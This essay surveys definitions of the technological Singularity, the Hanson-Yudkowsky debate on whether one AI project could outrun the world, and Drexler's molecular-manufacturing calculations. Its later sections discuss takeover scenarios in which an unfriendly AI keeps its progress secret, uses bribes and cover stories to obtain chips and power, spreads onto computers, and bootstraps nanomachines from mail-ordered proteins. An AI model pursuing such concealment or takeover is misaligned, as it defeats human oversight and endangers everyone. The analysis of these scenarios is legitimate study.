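# Which technological Singularity? Nanotechnology, cheap computing power and the inflection point

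## What people have meant by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology advances so fast, or minds so far beyond human ones appear, that life afterwards has little in common with life before. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence (AI). The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual description of something breaks down, as the equations of gravity do at the centre of a black hole. Writers on the future adopted the word in the second half of the twentieth century without agreeing on what it meant. Some use it for an event, such as the creation of a machine cleverer than any person. Others use it for part of a long historical curve, with or without such a machine.

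The choice has practical consequences, because people who tell the public that the Singularity is near may expect different things. Someone who expects a machine to outthink all of humanity within a week of its first run has good reason to finish all the safety work beforehand, while someone who expects progress to speed up over several decades and then slow down can reasonably plan to adapt along the way.

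### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The oldest use that later writers cite comes from an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's account of the conversation is one sentence long. It gives no date or mechanism for the singularity, does not mention thinking machines, and leaves unclear which of the two friends chose the word.

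The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, in a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. He supposed a machine that far outdoes every human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, the machine could design a better successor than people could, and the successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to explain to its makers how to control it. People often drop that condition when they repeat the line. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

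Good treated the explosion as beyond question, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, pointed out a missing step in the argument. Engineers make the easiest improvements first, so each later improvement may demand more ability than the one before. Feedback therefore leads to an explosion only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and does so for long enough to matter.

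Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used the word for the creation of superhuman minds. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces between people and computers so close that the users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now.

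Vinge based his case for upheaval on differences in speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which tests each variation in the world itself. Humans can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left the other animals. He called this superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. The two founding texts therefore describe different things, since a world could reach the point Ulam wrote about without any machine smarter than a person, and Vinge would not have called that a Singularity.

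Neither man's Singularity requires anything to become infinite. Vinge (2005) explained his choice of the word in a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Bostrom likewise takes the word to suggest extreme abruptness.

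Bostrom also observed that the expected date had receded by roughly a year per year. Good expected the event before 2000, Vinge before 2023, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, by 2045. But the three men were predicting different things, so the pattern is less damning than it looks. Good meant a superhumanly intelligent machine, while Vinge meant any superhuman intellect and gave 2030 as his outer limit. Kurzweil meant a steady acceleration of technology in general, which Bostrom contrasts with the near-overnight transformation in Vinge's account.

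### Nine meanings

By 2010 the uses had multiplied to the point where some critics wanted to drop the term. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted them into nine:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology: better tools let people develop the next tools sooner.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop.
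- Emergence of superintelligence: a mind appears that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, at whatever pace.
- Prediction horizon: beyond some date, people today could not foresee or understand events.
- Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells first combined into animals.
- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis forces the world to work differently.
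- Inflection point: progress reaches its highest speed and begins to slow.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date.

Many writers combine several of these meanings without noticing, and Sandberg finds more than one in Vinge's essay. He adds that the change might be local, with a single machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving together. It might also be fast or slow.

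Writers on AI discuss that last question using the word "takeoff", meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, so that people might argue over when it began and ended. "Fast" and "slow" are the more common words now. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, no longer use "singularity" much. They use "intelligence explosion" for Good's loop and "takeoff" for the passage to superintelligence. A takeoff need not involve any machine that improves itself, and one that starts gradually can still become very fast.

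### Three shapes of growth

Several of Sandberg's meanings are claims about the shape of a curve. On an exponential curve, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. Something that doubles every ten years is 8 times as large after thirty years and 1,024 times as large after a hundred. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date. No point on the curve is special, because the past looks flat and the future steep from every point.

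On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the quantity becomes infinite at the end of that period. This is singular growth, the kind behind the "infinite progress" meaning. Super-exponential growth is the broader term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. If the rate rises slowly enough, the quantity stays finite at every date. As Sandberg notes, few people, if any, expect a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbolic equation may still fit the data for a time and fail before the date when it predicts infinity.

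A logistic curve has a ceiling and looks like a stretched S. In Sandberg's equation, growth at any moment is proportional to the level already reached multiplied by the room left below the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, growth is proportional to 10 × 90 = 900 at level 10, 50 × 50 = 2,500 at level 50, and 90 × 10 = 900 at level 90. The absolute gain per year is therefore largest halfway up, at the inflection point, while percentage growth falls from the start.

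The early part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a forecaster with only early data cannot tell whether growth has a ceiling. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might have a ceiling if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, because each new fact would become harder to find as more become known.

### Claims that come apart

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people, along with a reply from Vinge, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, Bostrom, separated three claims that Vinge appeared to hold. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create minds smarter than human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that people today can know next to nothing about events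 after a certain point.

Any of these could be true without the others. Humans with better tools might speed up progress enormously while remaining the smartest minds, and a superintelligence might not speed it up much if it had to wait for slow experiments. Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence proved true but Unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He called the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that he regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which makes superintelligence the core of his concept.

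Bostrom objected mainly to Unpredictability, the view that we not only don't know the future but can't know it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. He thought some things were foreseeable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, rival agents would probably follow economic logic, and the values of the superintelligence's makers would shape the world it ruled. Bostrom noted that the third forecast holds only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

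A definition based on prediction also makes the Singularity relative to the observer, as a contributor to a 1997 mailing-list thread, *Re: Black Goo*, objected. If one person found a way to make a meaningful forecast, the Singularity would vanish for that person, though the machines and the explosive growth stayed the same. The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that formed around a magazine founded in 1988, saw a related problem. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues expected Vinge's horizon to recede as people approached it, as horizons do.

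In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided believers in the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision |
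| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting world will differ in kind from this one | Only an equally smart mind could predict a smarter one, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement, and capability surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

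The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, those minds can create still smarter ones, and this feedback loop makes the future strange. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict one another, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2045. A forecaster of the accelerating-change school, assuming that chips keep doubling in power every two years, would predict 27 doublings in the 54 years to 2099, a 134-million-fold increase. But the two-year doubling time depends on how long human engineers need to design each generation of chips and the machines that make them, and after 2045 the engineers would no longer be human. If the new engineers thought a thousand times faster, and if the work required only thinking,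 each doubling would take under eighteen hours and all 27 would take less than three weeks.

Thinking is only part of the work. If a tenth of each two-year doubling went on physical steps that thinking could not speed up, a doubling would take about ten weeks, and all 27 would take between five and six years. The forecaster's curve would still be wrong by a factor of ten. To keep it, one has to assume that far better engineers barely speed up engineering, which is the opposite of the strong intelligence-explosion claim.

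The forecast also conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, because it predicts what smarter-than-human engineers will build. Yudkowsky compares the problem to predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which a person could do only by playing at its level. But a spectator can predict that the stronger player will win without predicting any of its moves. The explosion school conflicts with the event-horizon school for the same reason, since it predicts that smarter minds will improve rapidly until they reach physical limits.

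### Eden's common core

Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), written for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, is more conciliatory. Eden argues that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, at a level where IQ scores lose their meaning. The second is acceleration in some quantity, such as intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output. The third is discontinuity, a turning point that might last hours or decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

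The formula fits Good and Vinge well, but it fits "all careful accounts" partly because Eden decides which accounts are careful. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and a turning point but not superintelligence, although Eden traces the modern sense of the term to that sentence. The inflection-point meaning includes acceleration followed by deceleration, but neither of the other features. Eden also concedes in a footnote that a definition in a 2013 volume he co-edited left out superintelligence because the editors took it as implied. Accounts that agree on "acceleration" may also measure different quantities, so one can be right while another is wrong.

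The physicist Eric Chaisson measures the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of galaxies, living things and machines, and finds that it has risen throughout cosmic history. He accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence is the next evolutionary step, but he denies that this step matters more than earlier ones. Eden presents this as a powerful argument against the Singularity, but Chaisson could just as well count as a believer under either of two definitions on Sandberg's list, accelerating change or the emergence of superintelligence.

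Eden finds an ambiguity even in the common core he identifies, and he blames it for endless confusion. In some accounts machines become superintelligent, which writers mostly treat as a threat. In others, humans become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and the tone is usually utopian.

### Three triggers

Definitions become easier to compare when one asks what sets the change off. Three of them have quite different answers.

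In one version, the Singularity begins when general AI, meaning an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is combined with molecular manufacturing. "Nanotechnology" often refers to fine powders, coatings and other ordinary products with very small parts, but molecular manufacturing means building products by placing molecules under programmed control, with machines that can copy themselves. Krieger and colleagues imagined desktop factories that could make almost anything physically possible, including duplicates of themselves within hours. Without such factories, an AI could design a better computer but would have to wait for human industry to build it. With them, it could build its own designs, including more computers for itself, as fast as the factories multiply. This version requires both technologies, and Bostrom noted that researchers had reached no consensus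 on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible.

In another version, the trigger is a discovery about software, that general AI needs little computing power, or compute. Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of numbers with decimal places it performs each second. They measure the total compute for a task in FLOP. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10^21 FLOP. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, or one order of magnitude.

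Suppose a company owns 10^21 FLOP/s of hardware when someone writes the first program to match a human mind. If the program needs 10^18 FLOP/s to think at human speed, the company can run a thousand copies. If it needs 10^15, the company can run a million. This surplus is a hardware overhang, a stock of computers so much larger than a new AI program needs that its owners can immediately copy the program or speed it up many times. Bostrom made the point about minds that people might one day copy from human brains into software. Copying such a mind could take only as long as copying a large file, perhaps minutes or hours, and people could keep making copies until the computers ran out.

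Vinge had already guessed in 1993 that software would be the tricky part, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But he doubted that speed was enough. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. A million fast copies of a competent engineer would be a formidable workforce, but people who define the Singularity by cheap computing power still need an argument that those copies would add up to superintelligence in the sense of *deeper* thought.

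In the inflection-point version, the Singularity is the time when technological progress is fastest. Krieger and colleagues start from a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, which has more brains at work and so produces the next technology sooner. They expect fundamental limits such as the speed of light to slow this process eventually, so progress must peak at some point. That time is "singular" only in the sense that it happens once. Yudkowsky complained that this is a definition without an argument. Its merit is that it requires neither general AI nor molecular manufacturing and is compatible with both. It is also by far the mildest of the three versions. On a logistic curve, half of all progress still lies ahead at the inflection point, and the pace stays close to its peak for some time afterwards.

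## Arguments about general AI and nanotechnology arriving together or apart

One version of the Singularity combines general AI with molecular manufacturing. Engineers might achieve one decades before the other, or one might make the other easy. The order affects how much warning people get and who holds power between the two inventions. Nobody has built a general molecular factory, so arguments for any particular order rely on reasoning about machines that do not exist. Most of that reasoning comes from the 1998 discussion that Hanson edited and from his debate with Yudkowsky ten years later.

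Hanson invited 34 people to comment in 1998, including Good and Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing. Neither Good nor Drexler commented. Of the thirteen people who did, Bostrom discussed nanotechnology most fully.

### Bostrom's four cases

Bostrom regarded superintelligence and nanotechnology, by which he meant mature molecular manufacturing, as the two most important future technologies. He left open which would come first but expected either one to lead fairly soon to the other.

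He argues in a single sentence that if superintelligence comes first, it should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. This assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas. A far better designer could supply a missing design, but would still have to wait for the results of slow experiments or for the tools needed to build the first tools.

If nanotechnology comes first, molecular factories would make it easy to build computers with more raw power than a human brain, but someone would still have to find the software. Bostrom thought programmers could let neural networks discover most of it by learning, or use genetic algorithms, which improve programs by simulated evolution. They could also write it by hand, which he thought less promising, or scan the brains of outstanding people, copy them into software and run these "uploads" faster than any living brain. He guessed that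 the learning methods would succeed soon after the hardware arrived, perhaps within a few years, but added that nobody could be sure. If they failed but scanning worked, the first superintelligences would be uploads. If both failed, the Singularity would be delayed.

This second chain of reasoning is stronger because it has a mechanism and a fallback, but its first step is less important than it looked in 1998. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of hardware, much like the approach Bostrom favoured. Ordinary chip factories made that hardware, so AI developers did not have to wait for nanotechnology, which is only one way to supply computing power.

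Bostrom then asked what would happen if one invention existed without the other. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the time, but no Singularity. Someone would still have to design every complex machine and medical instrument, and he thought several years would pass before factories made most things with nanotechnology. Vinge agreed that there would be no Singularity, but he expected tools and design problems to become so complicated that overall progress would level off.

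Bostrom thought that there might still be a Singularity if superintelligence arrived without nanotechnology. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, even though the Earth would not become a giant computer within days. He found this especially plausible if thinking and conscious experience count among the important features. If a few buildings full of computers did more thinking in a day than humanity does in a year, the roads, farms and power stations outside might look the same as they had the month before. People who define the Singularity as the arrival of greater minds would say that it had happened, while those who require both inventions would disagree.

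### Two jobs for nanotechnology

These cases are easier to test if we separate two ways nanotechnology could help a mind. Writers in this dispute often describe intelligence as optimisation, the power to steer the world towards a goal. A chess program steers the board towards positions where it wins. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn as much matter as possible into park benches, and its optimisation power would be its ability to do so. Nanotechnology could add to this power by giving the mind its own factories to act on the world and much faster computers to think with.

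In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the owner of a molecular factory may need very little from the outside economy. Atoms are perfectly uniform spare parts that can be found everywhere, and a factory that can make solar cells can supply its own energy. Most inventors depend more on outside suppliers, and a group's improvements compound only in the parts of the process it controls. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s, still had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and his team's inventions did not make those suppliers improve any faster.

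Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to produce uploads healthy enough to do research, with one country a day ahead. The order in which uploads and nanotechnology arrive decides whether that lead is harmless or overwhelming. If nanotechnology already exists, the uploads might run at ten thousand times human speed and do more than a year's work in an hour. They might use that work to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and would then do about eleven years of work in the next hour. If uploads come first, while computers are still slow, they might run at a hundredth of human speed, and the one-day lead would be worth about fourteen minutes of thought.

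Hanson asked in the comments whether the scenario depended on very local and very fast production. Yudkowsky replied that the important quantity was the stock of nanocomputers, and guessed that a cubic metre of them, drawing about a megawatt, could run more uploads than a team of ordinary researchers could match. On his figures, supplying the computing power takes only a small amount of nanotechnology, while rebuilding the physical world takes factories that multiply until they rival human industry. Ordinary chips can also supply some of the computing power. For rebuilding the physical world, the only alternatives to nanotechnology are human workers and conventional robots, which have to be built in conventional factories.

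Yudkowsky did not expect the race between uploads to happen. He thought that someone with such computers would instead use brute force to produce an AI indifferent to human welfare, and that the world would end shortly afterwards. His scenario is Bostrom's nanotechnology-first case with a worse outcome, and it has the same weakness of assuming that enough computing power can substitute for understanding.

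### Why a superintelligence might have to wait

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford opened the 1998 comments by predicting that a small group that surged ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disputed only that point. He thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not need the people they had left behind. Their disagreement is about what nanotechnology would be used for first, though neither used the word.

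Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would eventually achieve human-level AI, but he doubted that far more intelligent minds would follow at once, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected its effects to be gradual, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that companies had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for the gains in productivity to show.

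More wrote that physical change would take time unless full nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. This brings him closer to Bostrom than his conclusion suggests, since both men thought a sudden physical transformation required superintelligence and nanotechnology together. They disagreed about how long nanotechnology would take to follow superintelligence. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop it quickly, while More expected ordinary economic friction to slow everything down, including that development.

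His example of office computers is good evidence about a superintelligence that has to sell its services to existing firms, but weaker evidence about one that owns automated factories and has no staff to retrain. The comparison with human scientists is weaker still. As Yudkowsky later pointed out, the brain is tangled, undocumented and not designed for upgrades, whereas engineers can copy a program, change the copy and test whether it works better.

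Hanson attacked the feedback loop in his own comment. He described an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If the first step takes a month and every later step is equally hard, each step takes slightly less time than the one before, and infinitely many steps fit into 101 months, or about eight and a half years. But if each step is 2% harder than the last and the engineer is only 1% smarter, each step takes longer than the one before, and there is no explosion.

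Hanson thought that the second pattern was more typical because, as Bostrom also argued, the easiest improvements come first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of each further year eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Better computers had made chip designers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had also become harder to design. He added that thinking faster lowers the cost of some kinds of work once, which raises output once but does not by itself raise the growth rate afterwards.

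This is a good objection to an endless explosion and a weaker one to a large jump. Moving a mind from ordinary chips to nanocomputers might be the kind of one-time gain that Hanson described, but if it made the mind ten thousand times faster, it would still leave people behind.

Some writers had proposed that superintelligence or nanotechnology would be a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg set demanding conditions for this. It must be impossible to stop the technology with any other technology, or with simple responses such as hiding or infiltrating the owner's organisation. The owner must be far enough ahead to prevent others from developing anything similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these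 conditions, because the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected that superintelligence and nanotechnology would not meet them either, since neither would appear without years of earlier research, prototypes and competing groups.

Sandberg also asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely without outside help. Because modern projects need specialists in so many fields, he put the answer somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. General AI could change this estimate more than he allowed. A company with a large hardware overhang might run a million copies of one program, each trained in a different speciality. It would then have the workforce of a small nation, but it would still lack the nation's mines and factories.

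### Vinge's answer

Vinge's intuition was still that the transition would be extremely fast, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. His worst case was a fast takeoff during an arms race, with two countries spying on each other and taking greater risks as the race neared its last hours.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might never happen. In this scenario, the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold increase in hardware brings the same fixed gain. Large systems keep failing because of their complexity, and human-level AI never arrives. Vinge did not claim that this law was true. He said the Singularity would look more likely if engineers of very large systems moved from fully specified software towards unpredictable methods resembling biology. When he ranked the possibilities for the mailing list that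 September, he put a very fast takeoff first and no Singularity second.

If Vinge's law held, each tenfold increase in computing power would bring a fixed gain in intelligence, so a computer a million times more powerful would bring only six such gains. Nanotechnology would then be nearly useless for creating better minds, but it could still make solar cells and houses. The world would look like Bostrom's case of nanotechnology without superintelligence.

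Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival received little criticism at the time. Hanson did not address it because he believed Vinge had disowned it, but Vinge then said he had not. In *Singularity*, a message to the same list, Hanson (1998) admitted that his attempt at a focused discussion had failed. He had concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes after superhuman minds arrive, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about their timing. Hanson thought Drexler did the same, since he had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not publicly defended his dramatic private views about how soon it would come and how fast the world would change afterwards.

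### Could one project outrun the world?

Ten years later, in late 2008, Hanson debated Yudkowsky, who defended the timing, in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself. They mostly argued about locality, that is, whether one small project could pull ahead of everyone else put together.

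Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and emerges when it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this was possible, and offered Engelbart as the nearest real example. Engelbart saw early that computers could help to improve computers, led a skilled team and dazzled his profession with a demonstration in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

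Nanotechnology entered the debate as a possible exception, because a molecular factory might cut a project's ties to that community. Hanson had doubted this for years. He thought futurists overrate self-sufficiency, whether in space colonies, AI projects or Drexler's factories. He judged that a device able to make anything would need far more advanced AI than existed, because it would have to control quality, manage waste and recover from errors without human help. If he was right, full nanotechnology could not come long before general AI, and one branch of Bostrom's analysis would no longer apply.

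Even full automation would not make production local, he argued, since each group could automate one stage and ship parts to the others. Large plants also have an advantage in processing bulk materials. Their output grows roughly with their volume and the cost of their machinery with their surface area, so a plant twice as long, wide and high produces about eight times as much for four times the machinery cost. Yudkowsky pointed out that computing, by contrast, had mostly become local. A typical computer does its own calculations on general-purpose chips, although sending information to distant specialists costs almost nothing. Neither analogy settles whether molecular factories would make production local.

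Yudkowsky was surprisingly close to Hanson on the danger from nanotechnology alone. *Total Nano Domination* discusses the familiar fear that whoever first builds self-copying machines could take over the world with a week's lead. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some kinds could spread across the Earth in two days. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to doubt that such a lead would be enough. The machines' owner would still have to design weapons or means of surveillance in order to rule. Self-copying also develops gradually. A machine might make half of its own parts, then 90%, then all but one expensive chip, and rival countries would pass through these stages at about the same time. He also thought that Drexler was too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a faulty component would fail visibly, at once and without side effects.

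Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can win everything, even when all the competitors keep secrets. If it is steeper, a leader that keeps secrets can dominate, but sharing prevents this. If there are cliffs, a competitor can make one more discovery after a period of full sharing and then have the option of taking over. He guessed that nanotechnology belonged to the middle kind and insisted that AI had cliffs. He argued that an AI could rewrite its own program, spread onto existing computers and think much faster than people. Differently built AIs would also find it hard to use one another's improvements, so each project's gains would stay within that project.

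Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was exaggerating the importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and underrating content, the particular knowledge and skills that fill it. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and many of them share a common design, the whole sector might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson also thought that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would be nowhere near enough for one mind to match humanity. They would multiply its power by about a million, but a mind that starts with the power of one person would need about thirty-four doublings to match the world's roughly ten billion people. He saw no evidence in the history of AI research for so many great insights in quick succession.

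Yudkowsky answered that he expected several stages rather than one leap of that size. Human effort would take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and it would improve by several more afterward. If he and Hanson were measuring the same thing, the AI would still be four to eight orders of magnitude short of Hanson's ten when it obtained nanotechnology. So in the version of Yudkowsky's scenario that ends with one mind stronger than the rest of the world, nanotechnology supplies a large part of the strength, even though it does not start the process.

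Yudkowsky and Hanson briefly discussed in the comments how a new AI would get nanotechnology. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order a few proteins by mail from a commercial laboratory and use them to start building molecular machines. He saw no reason why this should not work, since the ribosomes in living cells are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson remarked that this assumed a great deal of intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

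The idea persists in a later scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI also kills everyone with self-copying nanomachines. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that scenario. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) resumed the argument about speed, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano arguing that takeoff would be slower.

### What survives if nanotechnology is slow

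If molecular manufacturing is possible but takes decades even with a superintelligence working on it, Bostrom's claim that great minds could change important things quickly would still hold for things that consist of information. A superintelligence could write software, prove theorems, trade, persuade and advise without any new factories. But his prediction that it would soon produce nanotechnology would be wrong, perhaps simply because experiments take time. If the work required fifty rounds of experiments, each depending on the last and taking two weeks in the laboratory, it would take nearly two years, however quickly the superintelligence thought between rounds. Yudkowsky's mail-order proteins would avoid this delay only if the superintelligence could get nearly everything right by reasoning alone.

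A local intelligence explosion could still happen, because the steps Yudkowsky thought most important use existing computers. He said an explosion lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep the secret for two years. Secrecy would be harder, though, for an AI that needed chips, electricity and laboratories from other people. Hanson said less local manufacturing was one of the things that made the scenario less worrying to him.

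A superintelligence's dependence on human industry would only partly protect people. They could cut off its supplies if they noticed the danger and agreed to act. But it could buy what it needed, and most suppliers do not ask why a customer wants electricity. Yudkowsky expected it to have no trouble with bribes and cover stories. It would need money and cooperation, as More argued, but existing companies routinely obtain both without revealing their plans.

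Slow nanotechnology makes detection the hardest of Sandberg's conditions for dominance to meet, because an owner without swarms of tiny sensors would have to find hidden rivals by ordinary spying. Another condition, willingness, does not depend on nanotechnology. In the debate, Yudkowsky asked whether an unfriendly AI that alone possessed nanotechnology would take over or trade. Hanson answered that it would fight if "unfriendly" meant that it saw itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not defined the word. Hanson hoped that AIs would want to keep the laws and property rights that protected them from one another, and would spare humans for that reason.

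If "Singularity" means the moment general AI gains efficient nanotechnology, it happens when the second of the two inventions arrives. If AI comes first and the factories take another thirty years, people would have thirty years of warning about physical upheaval. But they would have to solve the problem of control before those years began, by getting the first superintelligence's goals right, because it would already be acting on those goals, including when designing the factories.

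## Calculations and laboratory work on molecular manufacturing

The thirty-year wait in that example was arbitrary. The arguments about order of arrival would work equally well with three weeks or three centuries, because they assume that the factories will arrive. Calculations and laboratory experiments provide independent evidence about what molecular factories could do and how far away they are. In the calculations, the machines are extremely productive, but nobody has built one.

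### Drexler's factory

Drexler published the idea of molecular manufacturing in 1981, in a paper on protein design. Cells already build complicated molecular machines out of proteins. Drexler argued that people who could design proteins could build machinery that holds reactive molecules in exactly the right place, and use it to make devices to complex atomic specifications. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined self-copying "assemblers" that would transform medicine, industry and space travel, and warned that both assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth.

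Drexler (1991) later analysed the physics in detail in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, which became the basis of a technical book, *Nanosystems*, the following year. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, Drexler asked readers to distinguish between the capabilities described in his two books. He considers the case for the machines in *Nanosystems*, which are fixed in place inside a factory, stronger than the case for the small roaming assemblers of *Engines of Creation*.

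In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler's machines would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until the two bonded, a process called mechanosynthesis. The atoms inside the molecule would stay attached to one another, so the machine would have to control only the molecule's position and orientation.

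The speed comes from the small scale. An arm a million times shorter could swing back and forth about a million times as often, and its output relative to its mass would rise by the same factor. Drexler's arm would contain about 4 million atoms and perform about a million operations per second. If each operation added one atom, the arm would take about four seconds to add as many atoms as it contains.

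A single arm would still be useless for making anything visible. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) calculates that it would need more than a billion years to build one gram. A factory therefore needs enormous numbers of machines working side by side, and some way to join the pieces. Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains step by step. Tiny machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join those into bigger blocks, and so on. If every machine joined a thousand pieces, ten rounds would combine more atoms than a car contains.

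In Drexler's worked example, a system takes small organic molecules from a solution, sorts them and passes them through ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the one before. The system weighs about a kilogram and makes a one-kilogram object, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. If it could make all of its own parts, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

Meeting that condition would take a good deal of engineering. Phoenix, who admired Drexler's work, pointed out that the description omits the assembly operations, the robots that would perform them and how a computer would control the robots. Much of the chemistry would take place in mills, where each station performs one reaction over and over. Nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all its own parts. Phoenix tried to fill the gaps with a simpler design, but he had to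 assume that a working programmable fabricator, the small machine that does the chemistry, already existed.

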